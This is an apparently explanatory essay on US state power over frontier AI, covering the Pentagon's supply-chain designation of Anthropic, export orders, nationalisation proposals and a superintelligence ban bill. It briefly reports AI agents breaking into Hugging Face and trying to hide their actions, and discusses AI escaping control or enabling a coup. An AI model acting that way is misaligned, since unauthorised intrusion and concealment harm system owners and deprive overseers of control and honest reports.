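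The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and the majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour. The majority did not read FASCSA as requiring bad intent, so it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like § 3252, requires malice.

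The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. These appear to be the incidents that Lin found unconvincing. In her account, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

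| | § 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it matter that Anthropic had no hearing first? | Yes, it violated due process | No, the error was harmless |
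| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two statutes differ in wording, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the two cases involved the same facts and record. The judges therefore disagreed about the department's motive as well as the law. The appeals court's account explains why the department would stop buying Claude better than it explains why an assessment of technical risk should discuss the company's behaviour in the press.

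Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

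By the end of November, Lin's permanent injunction protected Anthropic's other business, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from defence contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, a longer list than the two restrictions Lin found in dispute.

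### Should a supplier have a say in war?

The department's case does not depend on whether Anthropic was a saboteur. Its strongest version is an argument about democracy:

1. Voters choose the politicians who decide how to defend the country.
2. The law already forbids the military to do some things with AI, and Congress can forbid more.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those politicians.
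4. The military should therefore buy AI only from suppliers that allow every lawful use.

Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Critics make much the same argument about legitimacy against letting AI companies set their own safety rules, so they cannot easily dismiss it here. Michael added a practical concern, saying that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

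The next supplier might also object to very different things. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. People who are glad that Anthropic refused the Pentagon may be less happy with Musk's decision.

Anthropic accepted the first premise. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. His defenders can answer the third premise by arguing that a company that declines to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build its own system. Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier. The four premises support ending the contract, but to justify driving away Anthropic's other customers, the department also needed to claim that refusal is itself a security threat.

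The second premise is weakest where the law lags behind the technology. Congress may take years to decide how far agencies can use AI to analyse data they buy, and until then a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to this analysis. The refusal was a small obstacle in this case because OpenAI took the work, but the public argument probably did some good, since OpenAI tightened its terms on surveillance within days.

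The economist Noah Smith has asked why AI should be in private hands at all if it is becoming a powerful weapon. No government would let a company own nuclear missiles and set conditions on their use. The question is awkward for Anthropic because the more dangerous it says AI is, the weaker its claim to control AI privately. It is also awkward for the department, which was willing to leave AI with any company that accepted its terms.

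One argument against state ownership of frontier models is that they have civilian uses as well as military ones. The same Claude that might help select targets also writes invoices, so a state that took over every such model would control much of the software that civilians use. Another is that the state already has an army and police. A country can also regulate weapons without owning the factories. Private companies make American fighter jets, for example, but need the government's permission to sell them abroad.

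### Forcing a company to supply

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can make a company provide its products, whereas procurement exclusion punishes a company by refusing to buy them. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

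Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so the dispute did not produce a ruling on whether the act could remove Anthropic's restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the company's usual terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were among its usual terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same Claude Gov with two contract clauses deleted. The government would have had a harder case if it had also wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks, because the retrained model would arguably be a new product.

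President Biden had already used the same act for AI safety. His October 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report safety test results for their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in 2025, and his administration used the act to threaten a company over its safety limits.

A president who wanted to go further and take over a provider would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike would have cut supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. The majority held that a president's power to seize industry must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given Truman that power.

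Later courts have relied especially on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it, so Truman's case fell into the weakest category. If a president sent officials to run Anthropic's data centres on his own authority, a court would probably begin with this precedent.

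*Youngstown* protects AI providers less than it might seem to. It restrains a president acting alone, but Congress could authorise a seizure, although the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took. A president who can cite a broad statute on procurement, production or exports may also get much of what he wants without seizing anything. The case does little to stop the government from refusing to buy from a provider. Anthropic cited it against Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude, but Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. Her First Amendment ruling protected Anthropic instead.

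### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to block all users for about three weeks. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country. Commerce also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is probably why the June order depended on users' nationality rather than their location.

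Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025 to restrict sales of the H20 chip to China. It is more doubtful that this power covers a chatbot. Commerce advised in 2009 that selling remote use of a computer is not in itself an export, and someone who sends questions to Fable 5 never receives its parameters. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, but this would be a weak reason to block harmless uses.

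A court would have had less power to review the order than Lin had to review the supply chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which Lin struck down the designation as arbitrary. Anthropic could still have claimed that the order was unconstitutional or beyond Commerce's legal authority. But according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the restriction ended through informal negotiations rather than a judge's ruling on whether the danger had justified it.

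Hacking was one of the dangers officials had discussed publicly. In May Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's Mythos model was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities. If the June order addressed the same danger, it had a reasonable safety case. Three weeks might have given software companies time to fix the most serious flaws. The order also took effect faster than an act of Congress could have.

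But the order was a poor fit for that danger. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the models while shutting out the security staff of a British bank. Restricting the hacking features, or users whose identity Anthropic had not checked, would have targeted the danger better if the company could have done so quickly enough.

The order may have been another punishment. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts, and Trump had threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against it. But the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which suggests that worry about the models was at least part of the reason. The suspension was probably a real attempt at safety intervention, made at the government's discretion and without court review. When a restriction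 ends in private talks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger has passed or the company has given the government something it wanted.

### When safety powers become leverage

The supply chain case produced better evidence of the government's motives because Section 3252 required Hegseth to put his decision in writing and notify Congress, and the lawsuit brought out Michael's memo and emails. Lin could compare the department's claims with what Anthropic's technology could do. If Commerce could have excluded Claude from defence contracts by letter, with little judicial review, the claim that Anthropic could shut the model down during a battle might have gone unanswered.

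The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA also affects safety directly. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the court counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Providers that want military contracts therefore have a reason to weaken their restrictions, or at least to say less about them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the risks.

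These events support Sacks's fear that officials will use power over AI against people who disagree with them. They give less support to his remedy of light AI regulation, because the government used existing procurement and export laws. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders would have applied to an order like the one in June if the government had cited catastrophic risk, but they would not have stopped the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over a contract.

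## A single government AI project

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned Claude, and the public learned of the dispute partly because Anthropic was free to talk about it. Neither condition would hold if all frontier AI development took place in a single project that the state owned or commanded.

Supporters of a single government AI project usually invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

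### Four ways to bring AI under the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected one by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or would be allowed to try. He predicted that the laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to join a national effort. They would then work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without literally being nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

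By December 2026 there was no single government AI project, and the AI providers were still separate companies. The historian Adam Tooze wrote that the White House had linked its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, with the Manhattan Project, in an essay published by Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project").

Nationalisation would go further than the contractor model Aschenbrenner favours, because the state would own the companies and employ their staff. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for this in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. It would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate the owners. Bernie Sanders values half the stock of the largest AI companies at around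 $7 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. All of it would be worth about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

A government could also take the computing power that AI companies need without taking over the companies themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. If the president reserved the largest data centres for a government project, the companies would keep their shareholders, but nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She adds that this might not work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

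The fourth method is public shareholding. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks the soft kind has already begun through subsidies, procurement, export controls and public computing power. The distinction can mislead, because a government that controls the data centres can choose a technical approach without owning any shares, whereas a fund that holds non-voting shares cannot.

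### Proposals for public ownership

The most detailed proposal is Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. A public fund would hold the shares and could not sell them. Congress could spend 5 per cent of their average value each year. Sanders estimates that the first annual dividends would be about $1,000 per person, or roughly $350 billion in total, which is 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund. He expects the cash to come from the companies' own dividends, but acknowledges that many of them make no profit.

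Congress could share the gains from AI without state ownership by taxing AI companies and distributing the money, as Amodei has suggested. Sanders also wants voting shares, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. However, a seven-member board appointed by the president with the Senate's consent would cast those votes, not the public. If the bill had been law in early 2026, presidential appointees might have been voting half of Anthropic's stock when the Pentagon issued its ultimatum.

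President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes. His administration took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and by June 2026 its $10 billion investment was worth about $50 billion, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* Trump has said he should have asked for more. Gains like that would give a government more financial reason to approve a company's models. Kalash warns against a government being a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and bar the fund from influencing regulators.

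OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a much smaller proposal, that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to a public fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that such a gift could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and head off public anger. That is a reason for suspicion, since a company that gives shares to its regulator may hope for something in return.

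A golden share would give the state less to gain from a company's profits. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim describes it as a share that lets a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. A government with only a veto could stop the release of the bank-hacking model but could not order the company to build one. The reach of the veto would depend largely on who decides what "public safety" means.

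### What a merger would gain

The strongest reason to merge the providers is security. A model's parameters are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it gets the model without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep a determined foreign state from stealing their models.

One site is also easier to guard than several. If each of five providers independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing its model to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. That is about four times the risk of a single project with the same 10 per cent chance. But foreign spies would all concentrate on the single project, and they would have more to steal because it would combine what five companies know. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project even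 though it was heavily guarded.

The government could also help protect providers' models without merging the providers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, make this point in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and consider the overall effect of a merger on security unclear.

A merger would end the race between domestic providers. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause largely because it had such competitors.

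A single government project would still have foreign rivals, and governments may be more hostile to one another than companies are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model with μ = 1, five companies whose enmity is 0.25 each choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Two national projects at full enmity choose 0.5, which raises the risk to 50 per cent. If the companies' enmity had been 0.5, replacing them with the two national projects would have reduced the risk from 60 per cent to 50. In the model, a merger therefore reduces the risk only if it does not make the remaining competitors much more hostile.

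Supporters also expect more public accountability, since officials answer to elected politicians and Congress would control the project's budget. This is a reasonable hope if the project works in the open, but measures that hide a model from foreign spies also hide it from voters, who cannot judge what they do not know about. State ownership also does not guarantee that more than one person makes the decisions. Gibbons points out that the US president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this.

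*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with lightly regulated private development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt over either. In their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse by terrorists or other malicious users from high to low, but raises the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. The ratings are their own judgements, but they identify the trade-off well, because a single project keeps dangerous models away from criminals by restricting access for nearly everyone.

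### One project and no rivals

If the leaders of a single project were wrong about how to make AI safe, the error would affect every frontier model in the country. Competing providers try different methods and can check one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. Thierer's argument that competition reveals which ideas work applies to safety methods too. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, which would help, but the same leaders would still decide which teams got computing power.

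Hadshar and Davidson think, very tentatively, that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western project would have comparable systems, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the government. A single project creates exclusive access by design, and that access would make an AI-enabled coup easier.

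Competing AI developers also help expose abuse. An engineer who leaves one company in protest can work for another, which has the knowledge and the commercial motive to investigate what she says. If there is only one frontier project, she has to leave the field when she quits, and secrecy law may forbid her to explain why. A competitor with an equally capable model could also help journalists or courts detect a hacking or propaganda campaign that the government was running with its own model.

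This objection is weaker if one company is about to gain a large lead over the others. The alternative to a state monopoly would then be a private monopoly, which would also have no rivals and would not face elections. The objection is strongest in conditions like those of 2026, when several providers had models of similar ability.

### The Manhattan Trap

A national project might also make the race with other states more dangerous. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a race would defeat its own purpose.

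If China believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, it would have a reason to strike first, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres. A project concentrated on one site would be an easier target. An AI able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. They could use it to end American democracy, which the project was meant to protect from Chinese dictatorship.

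Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might avoid provoking a Chinese attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, which would mean the race was too close to leave time for safety. Without good security, China could steal the work and erase the American lead, but good security would give China more reason to use force.

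They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, as in the friendlier version of the earlier payoff table. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table seems to list the second player's payoff first.) If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, so even rivals that deeply distrust each other could cooperate.

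That result depends on the payoffs, and another of Katzke and Futerman's examples gives the opposite result. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own AI would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares only about its survival will build. It should hold back if it also sees more than a 10 per cent chance that its project would cause a war or destroy its political system, or if inspections could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

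The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. If AI improves gradually, no state gains a decisive advantage, so states have less reason to race or attack pre-emptively. The argument doesn't rule out a slow national project either, although Beijing might find it hard to tell a slow project from a fast one. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a merger would intensify the race with China. Private companies could also alarm China if it expected Washington to take over the leading one.

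### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features that would make a government AI project safer. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. She also does not cover the concentration of power, so the test in the last column of the table is not hers.

| Feature | What it requires | Would it restrain abuse by the government? |
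|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, and protected channels for dissent | Partly, if staff can safely report misuse |
| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt training, and longer pauses need senior approval | Hardly, because officials can still misuse a finished model |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to refuse new training or internal uses | Partly, but they judge only technical safety |
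| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialised internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates risks | Yes, if the auditors are independent of the president |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises, including an internal coup | Only against plotters whom the president opposes |
| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with international agreements | Indirectly, by letting other countries see some of the project's work |
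| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority and speed of AI systems that do research | Indirectly, by keeping people involved |

The board looks like the strongest check. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members the way the United States chooses members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. An act of Congress would make the AI board's decisions binding, and a supermajority would have to approve each major step in a model's development. But she keeps strategic decisions away from the board so that it does not become too powerful. If a president ordered a technically safe model to compile files on his critics, the board might have no say.

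Auditors would be better placed to object. One option is a special inspector general, an official who can demand agency records and who reports to Congress. However, the president can usually remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. Staff who used the dissent channels would also take a risk. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the government's Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects them.

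The coup plan comes closest to addressing the danger Sacks describes. It provides for emergency shutdowns or military intervention if a group inside the project tries to seize power. This could work against a rogue director, but it would not work against a president who commands both the project and the army. The seven features are mostly designed to help a well-meaning government avoid an accident, and none of them leaves anyone else with a comparable model.

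### The atomic energy monopoly

The United States has had a state monopoly on a dangerous new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and nearly all the plants that made it. Inventors could not patent atomic weapons. Private contractors still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. The 1946 system combined state ownership with the kind of favoured contractor that Aschenbrenner expects.

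The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered information on making weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power. The information was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, unless the commission released it. Lawyers call this "born secret". The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States was death.

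Secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long. Soviet spies had obtained much of the bomb's design during the war, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The act also cut off Britain, a wartime partner, which built a bomb anyway. Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In a 1947 memorandum, the commission told staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Americans learned the full extent of the government's radiation experiments only in the 1990s.

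The commissioners were under a good deal of formal oversight. The Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress had the right to know what they were doing. This is discouraging for anyone who expects supervision by elected politicians to make a secret AI project accountable.

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. After eight years, the government monopoly had produced many bombs but no commercial power station, while Britain and the Soviet Union were building reactors to generate electricity. American manufacturers wanted the business, and President Eisenhower wanted private investors to share the cost. The new act let companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate it. Congress came to see this as a conflict of interest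 and abolished the commission in 1974, giving its regulatory work to a separate agency. A government that owned shares in AI companies and licensed their models would have a similar conflict.

The monopoly on weapons survived the change because military and civilian uses were fairly easy to separate. Reactor fuel usually contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference. But civilian and dangerous uses of AI can involve the same model and chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a forbidden computation from a permitted one. The state also had no civilian customers to disrupt in 1946, but if it took over frontier AI now, it would have to keep running a service that businesses use every day or shut it down.

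The state would also have to acquire expertise that it already had in 1946. The Manhattan Project had assembled the leading specialists under government contract, and few people outside it knew how to build a reactor. Tooze, writing for Caixin, stresses that AI grew out of private search engines and advertising. Even if a government bought every AI provider, the people who know how to train the next model could resign. Many specialists at American laboratories are also foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security could deter the best researchers from joining.

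AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Each atomic bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes a huge plant to make, while a copy of a model needs only storage space. Developers already publish open-weight models that are not far behind the frontier, and a state monopoly could not recall them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, so a government that wanted to repeat the policy of 1946 would have to control who may use large numbers of them. This would also ration the computing power that hospitals, banks and universities use for ordinary work.

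## Whether a ban on superintelligence enlarges the state

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence may require powers that officials can abuse, even though they could not censor or spy with a system that was never built. Sacks's objection may therefore still apply to a ban, though less directly than to a single government project, which would give control of frontier AI to whoever runs the state.

### Denying a capability and transferring it

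The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons but recognises five that already had them, which in effect reserves the capability for a few governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. They had to declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors watched, and the United States finished in 2023.

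A ban on superintelligence that worked like the Chemical Weapons Convention would weaken the argument from lost cooperation, which concerns governments with AI that can replace soldiers and officials. The government would never have the most capable of those systems. But it would keep today's models, which are already good enough to read everyone's messages.

The ban would also have to bind the government in practice. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. A government that secretly built superintelligence under a ban would face no domestic competitors, because the law would have removed them. So the ban needs inspectors from outside the government. Foreign inspectors could do this under a treaty without a world government behind them,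 just as the body that inspects chemical stocks works without a police force.

### The reply of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. They answer the objection about state power on the book's website, in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* Their argument has five steps:

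1. Governments already have the authority to ban dangerous technologies.
2. Ending one line of research matters a great deal to the AI industry but adds little to everything that governments already regulate.
3. Earlier bans and limits, such as those on chemical weapons and the nuclear arms treaties, did not lead to totalitarianism.
4. Enforcement need not be very invasive while advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
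5. The ban would apply to governments too.

They don't think the bar for state intervention should be low, only that superintelligence clears it.

The third step is broadly right, but prosecutors have used the ban on chemical weapons against people it was not meant for. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door knob and mailbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction only in 2014. If Congress defines what is forbidden broadly, prosecutors can use a ban on a weapon of mass destruction against ordinary offenders.

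Whether the fourth step holds depends on the date. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop within ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, but argue that "humanity does not need to let that happen". Preventing it would mean controlling research as well as data centres. In the book they suggest it would be safest to monitor anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and they want to outlaw the publication of research into more efficient AI methods.

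A ban on superintelligence would go well beyond an ordinary technology ban, since a mathematician could commit a crime by publishing a better way to train a model. In a discouraging nuclear precedent, the US government obtained a court order in 1979 that kept *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after about six months because a newspaper had printed similar information. The order did not make America totalitarian, but it was censorship, and it failed to keep the information secret.

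### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The main reason to expect that policing would have to grow comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has limited capacity for global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause a catastrophe even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent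 of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Governments would have had to stop nearly everyone who wanted to do this before they could try. Bostrom describes an extreme version of the necessary policing, in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers screen the recordings. He acknowledges that powers like these could also help a tyrant.

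Suppose ten groups could build a forbidden system, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of secretly doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 such groups, it is practically certain that at least one will succeed. To bring the chance back to 1 per cent, the police would have to reduce each group's chance to about one in a million, which they could hardly do without watching all of them closely.

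Superintelligence might need even more policing than "easy nukes", hypothetical nuclear weapons that people could make from glass and a piece of metal. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a builder with good intentions would cause the same disaster as a terrorist, so the police would also have to stop people who sincerely believed their system was safe. However, far fewer people could build a frontier model, because it takes much more than simple materials.

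Yudkowsky and Soares describe the present, and Bostrom describes where technology may lead, so both accounts can be right. Which one applies depends on how many groups could build the dangerous system. That depends on how many chips it takes, whether those chips have to sit in data centres that outsiders can find, and how quickly the cost of training falls.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

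Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill includes many provisions besides a ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both in committee after the November elections. They will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

Accounts of the bill differ, partly because Sanders announced it on 3 September without its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Sanders and Casar's early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar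 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The change matters because the best models of 2026 arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

The bill would also cover some systems less powerful than superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring list similar criteria, including accelerating AI research and entering secured computer systems without authorisation, but treat them as part of the definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in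 July and, as Axios notes, tried to hide their actions, so the bill might already cover them. Letting officials decide whether a model "deceives" people would give them a lot of discretion over ordinary products.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. Landes puts the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, so the pause would affect much of the existing industry. If officials could lower the threshold without a vote in Congress, they could bring many more companies under the pause.

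The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The president appoints cabinet secretaries and can dismiss them. A president who disliked the AI companies could leave posts empty and prolong the pause, while one who disliked the ban could appoint people who would approve everything. A board of experts would advise the department, but the sponsors do not say the board would have a veto.

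After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. Scripps News reports that companies would also need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and that regulators would get "full access" to their premises, employees and computer systems. This closely resembles the department that Sacks predicts. Inspectors could examine the bank-hacking model inside the company and perhaps run it, and the department could refuse to approve its release.

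Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor would have to prove a crime to a jury, and companies can normally challenge a federal agency's final decisions in court unless Congress has ruled this out. But a company that fears dissolution may comply with officials' demands before a judge hears the case.

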